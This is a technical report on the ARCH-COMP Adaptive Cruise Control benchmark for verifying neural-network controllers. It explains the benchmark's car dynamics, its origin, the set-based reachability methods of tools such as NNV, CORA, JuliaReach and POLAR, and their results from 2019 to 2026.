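# The Adaptive Cruise Control benchmark for verifying neural-network controllers (ARCH-COMP)

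## The problem the tools must solve, and where it came from

The Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) benchmark is a small test problem for software that proves safety properties of control systems run by neural networks. Two cars drive in the same lane. A neural network sets the acceleration of the rear car, called the ego car. The front car, called the lead car, suddenly brakes. A verification tool must prove that, for every starting position and speed within given ranges, the gap between the cars stays above a required distance for the next five seconds. The benchmark has been part of a yearly competition for such tools since 2019.

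### Why a test of the network alone is not enough

Most research on verifying neural networks treats the network as a standalone function. The tool checks whether every input in a given range produces an output in a specified range. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call such properties open-loop. For a cruise controller, an open-loop proof could establish that the network never commands hard acceleration when the gap is short, but not that the cars keep their distance. That depends on how the cars respond to each command, and the next command depends on their new positions.

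Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is the pair of cars, described by differential equations. The plant and the controller feed into each other, forming a closed loop. Every 0.1 s, the network receives new measurements and produces one command, which the ego car holds until the next one arrives. Engineers call this scheme sample-and-hold. The 0.1 s interval is the control period, so five seconds contain fifty control periods.

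The benchmark requires tools to determine whether the system stays safe for fifty rounds from every state in an initial set. This set contains infinitely many states, so no number of simulations from single states can cover it. Verification tools therefore compute with sets. The reachable set at a given time contains all the states the system can be in at that time when it starts anywhere in the initial set. Tools can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system can't reach one, and the tool reports the property as verified. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may be able to reach them or the over-approximation may just be too large, so the result is unknown. To report a property as falsified, a tool needs an actual violation.

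Any overestimate in the computed set of states can grow as it passes around the control loop. Suppose the set includes states in which the ego car is slightly faster than it can really be. The tool must then compute the network's commands for those states too, which widens the range of commands. That widens the next set of car states, which the network receives 0.1 s later. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) describes how such errors grow until the computed sets are useless for a proof. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau et al., 2019) adds that simply joining an existing tool for differential equations to an existing tool for networks leads to severe overestimation. Closed-loop verification therefore needed its own methods and problems on which to test them.

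### ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems (a hybrid system mixes smooth motion with sudden switches). It began in 2017 and accompanies the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). *Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, the organisers' 2025 page on CPS-VO, lists seven categories, from linear dynamics to stochastic models. One of them, Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS), covers systems with neural networks in the control loop. It started in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). Its eighth edition, in 2026, had four tools and twelve benchmarks.

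ARCH-COMP is called a competition, but it does not rank the tools. The tools' developers agree on the benchmarks in an online forum, run their own software on them and publish the results in a joint report. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks involves compromises that may favour some tools over others. In 2019 each team measured its run times on its own computer, and an independent evaluation then repeated the results. The organisers now run every tool on the same server, using Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs. The code is public. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, deals with open-loop properties of networks.

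### The benchmark in full

Six quantities describe the state of the plant: the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the equations are:

```
x_lead′ = v_lead
v_lead′ = a_lead
a_lead′ = −2·a_lead + 2·c_lead − μ·v_lead²

x_ego′  = v_ego
v_ego′  = a_ego
a_ego′  = −2·a_ego + 2·c_ego − μ·v_ego²
```

The first two lines for each car only define speed and acceleration. The third contains the physics. Here c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands, and a is the car's actual acceleration. Engine, brakes and the car's inertia delay the response. The actual acceleration moves towards the commanded one at a rate proportional to the difference between them, and covers about 63% of that difference in half a second. The last term, whose coefficient μ is 0.0001, slows the car in proportion to the square of its speed. This term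 is called friction in the older papers and air drag in the 2026 report. At 30 m/s it lowers the steady acceleration by only 0.045 m/s², but it is the only nonlinear term in the plant. Without it, a tool could use the simpler mathematics of linear systems.

The lead car's command is −2 m/s² throughout. The ego car's command is the output of the network, which has five inputs:

- the set speed v_set, fixed at 30 m/s (108 km/h);
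- the time gap T_gap, fixed at 1.4 s;
- the ego car's speed v_ego;
- the distance between the cars, D_rel = x_lead − x_ego;
- the relative speed, v_rel = v_lead − v_ego.

Two of the five inputs never change, so the network responds to three measurements. It receives neither car's acceleration. The network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and each of these neurons applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. With its single output neuron, the network has 101 neurons, which makes it very small. Some tools work with a second version that uses the smooth tanh function instead. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a page by the developers of one of the competing tools, provides both versions in runnable form.

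The initial set is a box:

| | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

At the start, then, the gap lies between 79 and 100 m, the ego car is at or just above its set speed, and the lead car is pulling away at about 2 m/s. Then the lead car brakes. The property to prove is

D_rel ≥ D_safe, where D_safe = 10 + 1.4 × v_ego,

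at every moment of the following 5 s. The 10 is a standstill distance in metres, and the second term is the distance that the ego car covers in 1.4 s. JuliaReach rewrites the property as x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego ≥ 10. In this form it is a single linear inequality, and the safe states are simply those on one side of a flat boundary.

Sasaki and colleagues, like the 2019 papers, introduce the property as a check for a "collision", but the formula is much stricter. At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 m, so an ego car with 51 m of clear road ahead of it violates the property. A car can therefore violate the property without colliding, though a proof of the property does rule out a collision within the five seconds.

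### From a MATLAB demonstration to a competition problem

The cars come from a software demonstration. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB and its simulation environment Simulink, sells a ready-made cruise-control component that dates from the 2018a release, according to MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System*. The component uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a model of the car to predict the car's motion, by default over the next 30 steps of 0.1 s. It solves an optimisation problem to find the best sequence of accelerations within set limits, applies the first, and repeats the process at the next step.

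A worked example from MathWorks, *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, contains almost every number in the benchmark: the set speed of 30, the time gap of 1.4, the default spacing of 10 and the sample time of 0.1 s. Its controller has the same five inputs as the benchmark's. It models each car with the transfer function 1/(s(0.5s + 1)), which describes how speed follows from commanded acceleration. As a differential equation, this is a′ = −2a + 2c, the benchmark's equation without drag. The citations also suggest that the benchmark came from MathWorks. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) cite MathWorks for the cruise-control system in *NNV*, a paper on the verification tool of that name, and the 2026 competition report cites the component's page.

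In the MathWorks demonstration, the lead car speeds up and slows down along a sine wave for 80 s, whereas in the benchmark it brakes once and keeps braking. The benchmark also counts a gap below the required distance, D_safe, as a failure, while in the demonstration such a gap makes the following car switch from holding its speed to restoring its spacing.

Tran and colleagues trained the neural network to imitate and replace the MPC controller. The network solves no optimisation problem and contains no constraints, and it needs to be verified because nothing guarantees that it stays within the original controller's limits. The competition reports misleadingly say that the network computes optimal control actions that satisfy constraints on distance, speed and acceleration. They took this sentence from the product documentation and substituted the neural network for the component it originally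 described.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who were also developing NNV, turned the demonstration into a verification problem. Two publications from 2019 define the problem with identical equations, ranges and property. The first is the benchmark proposal that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues presented at that year's ARCH workshop. Its stated motive was that researchers lacked a common set of problems for evaluating and comparing closed-loop verification methods. Besides cruise control, the proposed set included pendulums, a quadrotor and a car too weak to climb a hill in one run. To show that the cruise control problem could be solved, they reported a first proof with NNV, which took about five minutes on average.

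The second publication is by Tran and colleagues, and later reports cite it for the equations. The reinforcement learning in its title, a method that trains a controller by trial and reward, refers to a separate study of emergency braking in the same paper. Tran and colleagues used the cruise controllers to test an extension of their verification method to nonlinear plants.

Both publications included four networks, with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Tran and colleagues divided the 20 m range of the lead car's starting position into ten slices of 2 m and ran NNV on each. NNV completed the proof for all ten slices only with the five-layer network. With the three-layer network, it failed on the slice from 90 to 92 m. It proved no slice below 96 m for the seven-layer network, and none below 100 m for the ten-layer network. The benchmark in the first competition still included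 all four networks, though NNV's developers presented results for the five-layer one. The 2026 definition includes only that network, most likely because NNV had verified it on every slice in the first experiments, although the reports do not give a reason.

In a harder variant by Tran, Yang and colleagues, the lead car brakes with a command of −5 m/s², starting only about 60 m ahead of the ego car and travelling no faster than it. The competition uses the easier scenario.

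### A car that never reacts

A short calculation, made for this report using only the equations and ranges given above, shows how gentle it is. The calculation starts from the least favourable corner of the initial set, with the lead car at 90 m and 32 m/s and the ego car at 11 m and 30.2 m/s. It ignores drag and assumes that the ego car holds its speed, as if it had no controller.

With a command of −2, the lead car's acceleration after t seconds is −2(1 − e^(−2t)). Adding this up over time gives its speed, 33 − 2t − e^(−2t), and adding up the speed gives its position. Subtracting the ego car's position, 11 + 30.2t, leaves

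gap(t) = 78.5 + 2.8t − t² + 0.5e^(−2t).

The gap starts at 79 m and grows to about 80.5 m after 1.4 s, because the lead car begins faster than the ego car and takes time to lose that extra speed. The gap then shrinks to 67.5 m at 5 s, which is 15 m more than the 52.3 m required for a car at 30.2 m/s. It falls below the required distance only at about 6.7 s, and the cars would touch after about 10 s. Drag on the lead car would reduce the gap at 5 s by roughly half a metre.

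So a car that never reacts also meets the five-second property from every state in the initial set. A proof of the property is therefore weak evidence that the network drives well, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed the benchmark to test tools, not to certify controllers. A tool has to follow the network through fifty rounds whether or not the network does anything useful in them. The 15 m is the room a tool has for over-approximation, and the first experiments show that a tool can use it up. Where NNV failed to find a proof for the other three networks, Tran and colleagues searched for real violations by random simulation and found none for any lead position between 70 and 110 m. They did find violations for all four networks between 65 and 70 m, where the ego car starts with only a few metres to spare and braking does not prevent the violation.

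A network can still violate the property by doing worse than a controller that does nothing. By the same arithmetic, an ego car that responded to the braking with a constant command of +2 m/s², the upper limit in the MathWorks example, would violate the property after about 3.9 s. A proof has to rule out such behaviour for every state in the box.

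## How the tools prove that the gap stays safe

The initial set is a box in which four quantities vary, the two positions and the two speeds. A set-based proof shows that D_rel(t) ≥ D_safe(t) for every starting state in this box and every time t from 0 to 5 s. Simulating only the sixteen corners would not prove this, because the neural network's commanded acceleration can rise and fall several times between one corner and the next, so the worst case may lie away from the corners.

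The proof covers only the model and doesn't guarantee that a real car keeps a safe gap on the road. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) assumes, as is common, that the network computes its command instantaneously. The benchmark also gives the network speeds and distances without sensor error.

### One control period

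Most of the tools run the same loop. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set it out for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. For the cruise controller, one round goes as follows:

1. Take the set of states at the start of the control period. In the first round this is the initial set.
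2. Form the network's inputs. Two are the constants 30 and 1.4. In the first round the others are an ego speed of 30 to 30.2 m/s, a gap of 79 to 100 m and a relative speed of 1.8 to 2.2 m/s.
3. Pass this set through the network layer by layer, to obtain a set that contains every command the network could give.
4. Add the command to the six state variables as a seventh, with a rate of change of zero. This holds it constant for 0.1 s.
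5. Enclose all solutions of the differential equations over the 0.1 s. This gives one set for the end of the period and another that covers every moment within it.
6. Compare D_rel with D_safe on the set that covers the whole period. Then drop the old command from the end-of-period set and start the next round there.

The fiftieth round ends at 5 s. If no round has turned up a state with too short a gap, the proof is complete.

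A tool can compute the network's inputs without losing precision, because they are only sums and differences of state variables. It does lose some if it records a separate range for each input. For example, when the ego car is travelling at 30.2 m/s, the lead car is at most 2 m/s faster, but separate ranges allow a relative speed of 2.2 m/s at that ego speed. The differential equations add very little error, because drag is their only nonlinear term, and over a speed range of 0.2 m/s it departs from a straight line by about a millionth of a metre per second squared. The main sources of error are therefore the network and the exchange of sets between the network and the plant.

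### One neuron

Most of the set representations in use handle the weighted sums in each layer exactly. A ReLU neuron is also easy to handle when its input is known to be positive, because it passes the input on unchanged, or known to be negative, because it outputs 0. It is harder to handle when the input's range includes both positive and negative values.

Take a neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 2. Its output stays at 0 until x reaches 0 and then climbs to 2. A common enclosure replaces this bent line with a straight band:

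y = (2/3)x + 1/3 ± 1/3

For a general range from l to u, Kochdumper and colleagues use a formula with slope u/(u − l) and with offset and error both equal to −ul/(2(u − l)). The upper edge of the band meets the true curve at both ends of the range, and the lower edge touches it at the kink. The band therefore contains every output the neuron can produce over that range, along with many it can't. For the range from −1 to 2, for example, the band allows outputs down to −2/3 at x = −1, although a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number.

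The band is usually a better choice than the plain range of outputs, 0 to 2, even though the range looks tighter, because the band keeps the link between output and input. Suppose the next layer computes y − x. The true result lies between 0 and 1. A tool that uses only the separate ranges of x and y can only bound it between −2 and 3. With the band, the difference becomes −x/3 + 1/3 ± 1/3, which lies between −2/3 and 1, an interval a third as wide.

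A curve fits the kink better than a straight line. For this neuron, one of the parabolas that Kochdumper and colleagues propose is (2/9)(x + 1)². The true output is never more than 0.22 below it or 0.125 above it, so the band is about half as thick as with a straight line. The benchmark's network has 100 hidden neurons in five layers, and any remaining error in one layer enters the weighted sums of the next.

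### From one period to fifty

An error in the computed command has little effect at first but a large one if it recurs. If the upper bound on the ego car's command is 1 m/s² too high for one control period, the computed position at the end of that period is off by only 0.3 mm, because the car responds with a delay. If the same error recurs in all fifty periods, the computed position after 5 s is 10.25 m too far forward and the computed speed is 4.5 m/s too high, which adds another 6.3 m to the required distance. The two effects total about 16.5 m, more than the 15 m margin of a car that holds its speed.

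This sum leaves out feedback, which can make the error much larger. In a toy system, a quantity x starts between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of x in every round, so the true range halves each time. A tool that treats the state and the command as unrelated adds a command between −0.5 and 0.5 to a state between −1 and 1, and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5 in the first round. After fifty rounds, the true range extends about 10⁻¹⁵ either side of zero, while the computed range extends more than 600 million.

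Schilling and colleagues attribute the failure of simple tool combinations to this kind of loss. The plant tool and the network tool represent sets differently, so every switch between them requires a conversion, which discards some of the links between variables. The accumulated error is called the wrapping effect. For example, enclosing a narrow, tilted set in an upright box adds corners that contain none of the set's states. The next round treats those corners as real states and then encloses the result in another box.

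The final comparison can suffer in the same way, because D_rel depends on the ego car's position and D_safe on its speed. If the controller brakes when the gap is short, the shortest gaps go with the lowest speeds. Suppose only two states were possible, a gap of 50 m at 25 m/s and a gap of 75 m at 30 m/s. The required distances are 45 m and 52 m, so both states are safe. But separate ranges put D_rel between 50 and 75 m and D_safe between 45 and 52 m. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out a 50 m gap when 52 m is required, even though neither state has that combination. A tool avoids this by subtracting D_safe from D_rel first and then bounding the difference. For a car that never reacts, separate ranges lose almost no precision, because a higher speed then both shortens the gap and lengthens the required distance.

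JuliaReach's benchmark script combines the two distances in one inequality, but it checks the inequality on boxes, which discard the link again. Boxes also ignore that the cars move together. Each car covers about 3 m in a control period, so a single box for the whole period includes the combination of the lead car's position at the start and the ego car's position at the end, which makes the gap look about 3 m too short. The check still succeeds because the margin is large enough. The boxes are used only for this check and not for computing the next step, so their error does not accumulate.

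### Verified, falsified, unknown

All these errors can only enlarge the computed set, so a "verified" result is trustworthy unless the software has a bug. A loose enclosure can prevent a tool from proving that the gap stays safe, even when it does.

If the computed ranges of D_rel and D_safe overlap, the result is only "unknown", which is why Schilling and colleagues speak of one-sided guarantees. In *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), "unknown" also includes runs that ended early because the computed sets had grown too large. No algorithm can avoid this verdict in every case, since exact reachability is undecidable for this general class of systems. A tool can, however, split the initial set into smaller pieces and verify each one separately, which usually tightens the enclosures but takes more time.

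A "falsified" verdict requires a real violation. According to Tran and colleagues, NNV looks for one whenever it finds an overlap, by simulating from 1,000 random starting states. If one of them violates the property, the verdict is "unsafe". Otherwise it remains "unknown". Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021) warn in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* that ordinary simulation may give wrong results because it has numerical errors. JuliaReach therefore picks a single starting point but follows it with the same set computation that it uses for proofs. CORA first looks for a violation by simulation and then confirms it with reachability analysis, according to Sasaki and colleagues.

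### How the tools differ

The tools differ mainly in how they represent sets and in how much of the relationship between the cars' state and the network's command they preserve at each control step.

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets | zonotopes, through CORA |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
| POLAR | Taylor models with Bernstein polynomials | Taylor models |
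| Verisig | differential equations in place of neurons | Taylor models |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals or polytopes |

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a number of direction vectors g, each multiplied by a factor ζ that ranges from −1 to 1:

x = c + ζ₁g₁ + ζ₂g₂ + … + ζₚgₚ

The result is a convex shape, symmetric about its centre. A zonotope links two variables through a shared factor, which makes them move together. The straight band around a ReLU neuron suits zonotopes well because it needs only one new factor, for the ± 1/3.

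**NNV** uses star sets, which are like zonotopes with additional linear inequalities on the factors, so they need not be symmetric. For the neuron with input between −1 and 2, NNV can use the triangle y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (2/3)(x + 1), which has half the area of the band. It can also compute a ReLU network's output exactly by splitting the set in two wherever a neuron's input range straddles zero. In the worst case, this doubles the number of sets at every neuron, giving 2¹⁰⁰ sets for 100 neurons. With a linear plant, the state and command share the same factors, and Tran and colleagues say this prevents the explosion of error they saw with ordinary polyhedra. For the benchmark's nonlinear plant, NNV uses CORA's zonotopes instead, and Schilling and colleagues attribute its loss of precision to that switch.

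**CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the factors, such as ζ₁²ζ₂, and so can describe curved, non-convex sets. They suit the parabola approximation of a neuron because a polynomial of a polynomial is again a polynomial. CORA expresses the command in the same factors as the state, which preserves the link between them when it joins the two sets. For the plant, it approximates the differential equations with polynomials and adds a bound on the error. The number of terms grows in every layer, so for deep networks Kochdumper and colleagues recommend simplifying the set repeatedly. They also suggest straight bands as an alternative, since these don't add such terms.

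**JuliaReach.** A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a remainder, an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Taylor models suit differential equations, while fast zonotope methods exist for networks, so Schilling and colleagues convert between the two. Their method turns the linear part of the polynomial into a zonotope exactly and encloses only the curved part and the remainder in a box. For example, a term 0.6x², with x between −1 and 1, becomes 0.3 ± 0.3. Zonotopes of this special form convert back to Taylor models without loss. The method also keeps the cars' own Taylor model from the previous round and replaces only the command, which preserves the links among positions and speeds. Kochdumper and colleagues object that enclosing a Taylor model in a zonotope still loses some dependencies. The loss is evidently tolerable for the nearly linear cruise-control plant, since the benchmark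 script uses polynomials of order five in time but only order one in the state.

**POLAR.** Huang and colleagues run Taylor models through the network as well, so the command remains a function of the starting state. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) stress in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* that POLAR approximates the function that takes a starting state to a later state, not just the range of later states. Taylor expansion fails at the ReLU kink, where the function has no derivative, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial there, built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU, this polynomial never lies below the true function and exceeds it most at the kink, so POLAR can compute the exact thickness of the band. For the example neuron, order one gives the same straight band as before, and order two reduces the thickness from 0.67 to 0.44.

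POLAR also stores remainders with the matrices that have acted on them and evaluates the product at the end, instead of enclosing the remainders in a new box after each layer. In one setting of a quadrotor problem with twelve state variables, this reduced the remainder after fifty steps from 0.0018 to 0.00022. Kochdumper and colleagues still list rapid growth of the remainder as POLAR's weakness.

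*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the network into a set of differential equations. For a tanh neuron with input x, let g(t) = tanh(tx). Then g starts at 0, changes at the rate x(1 − g²), and equals tanh(x) at t = 1. Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore gives the neuron's output. Verisig does this for a whole layer at once and then switches to the next layer, which makes the network a hybrid system. Flow*, an existing tool based on Taylor models, can then follow the network and the plant in one continuous computation, with no conversion between them. The method is slow because it needs two variables per neuron in a layer, or 40 for the benchmark's network. It also can't handle ReLU, because a ReLU output stays at 0 and then abruptly leaves it, which the solution of a smooth equation of this kind can't do. The later Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through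 the layers directly, but still requires smooth activation functions.

**CROWN-Reach** bounds the network's command between two linear functions of its inputs. For the example neuron, the upper line is (2/3)(x + 1), and the lower one can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, which the tool can adjust to tighten the final bounds. It combines the linear functions symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models of the cars, which preserves how the command depends on the state. If the result is too loose, it splits the set of states and processes the parts in parallel, on graphics processors where possible.

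**immrax** (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) is a Python toolbox that reduces the set computation to a single simulation of a larger system. In its simplest form, this embedding system has a lower and an upper bound for each of the six state variables, making twelve variables in total. For instance, the lower bound on a car's position advances at the lower bound on its speed. One trajectory of the bounds then encloses every trajectory of the cars. Plain intervals discard the relationships between variables. A newer version, described by Sasaki and colleagues, tracks polytopes, which can also bound weighted sums of the variables. Both versions update the network's command continuously, whereas the benchmark holds each command for 0.1 s, so an immrax proof applies to a slightly different closed loop from the one the benchmark defines.

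Sherlock fits a polynomial to the whole ReLU network, bounds the error of the fit, and passes the polynomial and error bound to Flow*. VenMAS and OVERT work in discrete time and describe the plant with piecewise-linear functions. This lets them encode the safety question as a mixed-integer problem, with binary variables that indicate whether each ReLU neuron's input is above or below zero.

GoTube uses optimisation to build a tube around the trajectories that start in a ball of initial states, and guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence rather than certainty, that the tube contains them all (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). The advantage of this method is that errors do not accumulate from one time step to the next.

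## Competition results from 2019 to 2026

In 2026 all four participating tools verified the cruise-control benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues report that, on the competition's server, immrax took 0.12 s, JuliaReach 0.49 s, CROWN-Reach 2.92 s and CORA 3.18 s. In 2020 no entrant proved the property for the original network in continuous time.

The 2026 proofs needed little effort. No entry reports splitting the initial set for this problem, whereas Tran and colleagues split it into ten slices in 2019. immrax used its interval method here, but its more precise polytope method on every other benchmark it entered. Separate ranges for D_rel and D_safe were enough for the proof because the two ranges never overlap.

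### A controller without the hold

The fastest time, from immrax, is for a slightly different problem, because the tool still uses continuous feedback instead of the 0.1 s hold. When immrax first took part, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this changes the verification problem and can change the verdict.

The type of feedback also changes the result for another benchmark, an inverted pendulum whose controller has half a second to bring the angle into a required range. The tools other than immrax that solved this problem in 2025 and 2026 proved that the controller succeeds when it holds each command for 0.05 s. With continuous feedback, it fails in a simulation by immrax's developers that starts in the upper corner of the initial set. A controller can therefore do worse when it reacts continuously than when it reacts in steps, so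 a proof for one case doesn't establish the other. The organisers name attitude control, the problem of turning a rigid body, as a second benchmark where the type of feedback matters. The evidence for that benchmark is unclear because immrax's results table lists the property as falsified, while the accompanying text describes it as verified.

For the cruise controller, verification would very probably give the same result for both loops, because a held command is never more than 0.1 s old and the safety margin is several metres wide. The other three tools proved the property with the hold.

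### Every edition

In the table, "as defined" means the five-layer ReLU network, the full initial set, continuous time and the 0.1 s hold.

| Year | Tool | Problem | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NNV | five-layer ReLU network | verified, in the benchmark proposal | about 5 min on average |
| 2019 | Sherlock | a slice of the initial set | run completed | under 4 s |
| 2019 | Verisig | retrained tanh network, smaller initial set | verified | – |
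| 2020 | NNV | as defined | unknown | – |
| 2020 | ReachNN* | smoother replacement network | verified | 529 s |
| 2020 | VenMAS | discrete time | verified | 28.84 s |
| 2020 | OVERT | discrete time | property not checked | – |
| 2021 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | about 0.5 s |
| 2021 | NNV | as defined | verified | – |
| 2021 | Verisig | tanh network, smaller initial set | verified | – |
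| 2022 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | under 1 s |
| 2022 | POLAR | as defined | verified | 1.9 s |
| 2022 | CORA | as defined | verified | 2.58 s |
| 2022 | NNV | as defined | verified | 18.6 s |
| 2023 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | 0.47 s |
| 2023 | CORA | as defined | verified | 5.70 s |
| 2023 | NNV | as defined | verified | 24.98 s |
| 2024 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | 0.80 s |
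| 2024 | JuliaReach | tanh network | verified | 0.42 s |
| 2024 | CROWN-Reach | as defined | verified | 2.59 s |
| 2024 | CORA | as defined | verified | 4.72 s |
| 2024 | NNV | as defined | verified | 25.00 s |
| 2024 | GoTube | statistical guarantee | verified with 90% confidence | 90.45 s |
| 2025 | immrax | continuous feedback, no hold | verified | 0.07 s |
| 2025 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | 0.64 s |
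| 2025 | CROWN-Reach | as defined | verified | 2.53 s |
| 2025 | CORA | as defined | verified | 3.09 s |
| 2025 | NNV | as defined | verified | 26.75 s |
| 2026 | immrax | continuous feedback, no hold | verified | 0.12 s |
| 2026 | JuliaReach | as defined | verified | 0.49 s |
| 2026 | CROWN-Reach | as defined | verified | 2.92 s |
| 2026 | CORA | as defined | verified | 3.18 s |

### Altered problems in 2019 and 2020

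In the first two editions, most entrants changed the problem to suit their tools. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) report in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* that the tools verified, on average, fewer than two of the five benchmarks in 2019. That figure includes two cases in which a tanh network replaced a ReLU network because one of the tools required it.

The changes alter the original problem to different degrees. Sherlock's slice is still part of the benchmark, since proving every slice would prove the whole. Verisig can't handle ReLU, so its developers trained a new network with tanh neurons, and they also used a smaller initial set. Their proof doesn't carry over to the ReLU network, no matter how closely the two networks agree in simulation.

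The same applies to ReachNN*, which approximates the network with a polynomial. The faster the network's output can change with its input, the larger the error bound on this approximation. In 2020 ReachNN* verified the cruise controller only after its developers had distilled the network, which means training a second network to imitate the first. They made the second network smoother, which tightened the error bound enough for a proof. The original network had itself been trained to imitate MathWorks' model predictive controller. Distillation is sensible for an engineer who is free to choose the controller, because the distilled network can replace the old one in the car, but it makes the result an inadequate test of whether a tool can verify a given network.

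VenMAS kept the network but replaced continuous motion with discrete steps. The competition's later reports define the discrete versions of their benchmarks by forward Euler integration, in which every quantity keeps its current rate of change for a whole step. With steps of 0.1 s, this changes the cruise-control problem very little. For an ego car that never reacts, starting from the least favourable corner of the initial set, the gap after 5 s is 68.0 m instead of 67.5 m. A discrete-time proof doesn't formally cover the moments between steps, but this half-metre difference is small compared with the margin of about 15 m. OVERT also worked in discrete time and computed the sets of reachable states, but its developers did not check them against the required distance, so it produced no verdict.

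### NNV's change of verdict

NNV, the tool from the group that proposed the benchmark, could not guarantee safety in 2020 but verified the safety property in 2021. The competition reports do not explain the change.

The controller is an unlikely cause. NNV had already proved the property for the five-layer network in 2019 by cutting the initial set into slices, and VenMAS proved the discrete-time version in the same year that NNV failed. NNV's 2020 result was only "unknown", so the tool may have become more precise since then. In the 2023 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list improvements since the tool's first publication, including smaller over-approximations of the plant's reachable sets from one control step to the next. They credit these improvements with two new proofs for a different benchmark, but don't mention the cruise controller.

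An error in the benchmark files is another possible explanation. A note in the 2020 repository mentions typos that the maintainers fixed later, but it is unknown whether any of them affected NNV's run. Comparing the two editions' results therefore doesn't reliably show how the tool changed.

### Routine proofs from 2021 onwards

JuliaReach entered in 2021 and verified the benchmark in half a second. Every tool that has entered since then has also succeeded on its first attempt, at least on its own version of the problem: CORA and POLAR in 2022, CROWN-Reach and GoTube in 2024, and immrax in 2025. No tool has returned "unknown" on the benchmark since 2020.

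Unlike the results of the four sound tools, GoTube's result holds only at a chosen confidence level, which its developers set to 90%. This level applies to the computed tube as a whole and does not mean that 90% of the starting states are safe. In the 2024 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive but warn that a comparison with the sound tools "may not be fair". The cruise controller was GoTube's slowest benchmark, at 90 s. Most of the others took less than 6 s, including several that are much harder for the sound tools. GoTube's resistance to accumulating errors brings little benefit on this benchmark because the other tools already cope with them.

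The description of GoTube's result mistakenly defines safety as D_safe − D_rel ≥ 0, the reverse of the property. As written, the condition fails at the start of every run, because the initial gap is always at least 26 m longer than required.

### Comparing run times

Through 2022, developers timed their tools on their own machines. Since 2023, all tools have run on one server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. CORA's time rose from 2.58 s in 2022 to 5.70 s in 2023, and NNV's rose from 18.6 s to 24.98 s, but these increases don't prove that either tool became slower, because the hardware also changed.

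Times on the shared server have changed little. NNV took between 25 and 27 s for three years, and 2026 was the first edition in which it did not take part. CROWN-Reach has stayed between 2.5 and 3 s. CORA's time fell from 5.70 s to 3.18 s. JuliaReach took 0.47 s in 2023 and 0.49 s in 2026, but was slower in the years between.

Factors other than the verification method also affect JuliaReach's run times. Between 2023 and 2024, its developers loosened the error tolerance for this benchmark by a factor of a thousand and lowered the order of the Taylor expansion in time from six to five. Both changes should have reduced the computation needed, but the run time rose to 0.80 s. A likely reason is that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, as Sasaki and colleagues reported two years later. They also reported that the developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries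 partly because of this slowdown. Some of the speed-up in 2026 therefore restored earlier performance.

Differences between tools need the same care. The organisers advise readers to allow for the efficiency of each tool's programming language. The reported times also don't all cover the same work. In 2023, CORA spent 1.63 s of its 5.70 s on a preliminary search for violations. immrax compiles its code just before running it, and the organisers do not state whether its 0.12 s includes that step. Such details can hardly explain all of a fiftyfold difference like the one between JuliaReach and NNV in 2023. CORA's and CROWN-Reach's times in 2026 are too close to show which tool is faster.

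The developers also tune their tools separately for every benchmark. In 2026 CORA's team still adjusted the tool's parameters for each problem to balance precision against time. Published times therefore come from runs with settings the developers already knew to work, and exclude any time spent finding them. In 2024 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed an additional "out of the box" comparison on unseen problems, with no tuning allowed, but the next two editions did not include one.

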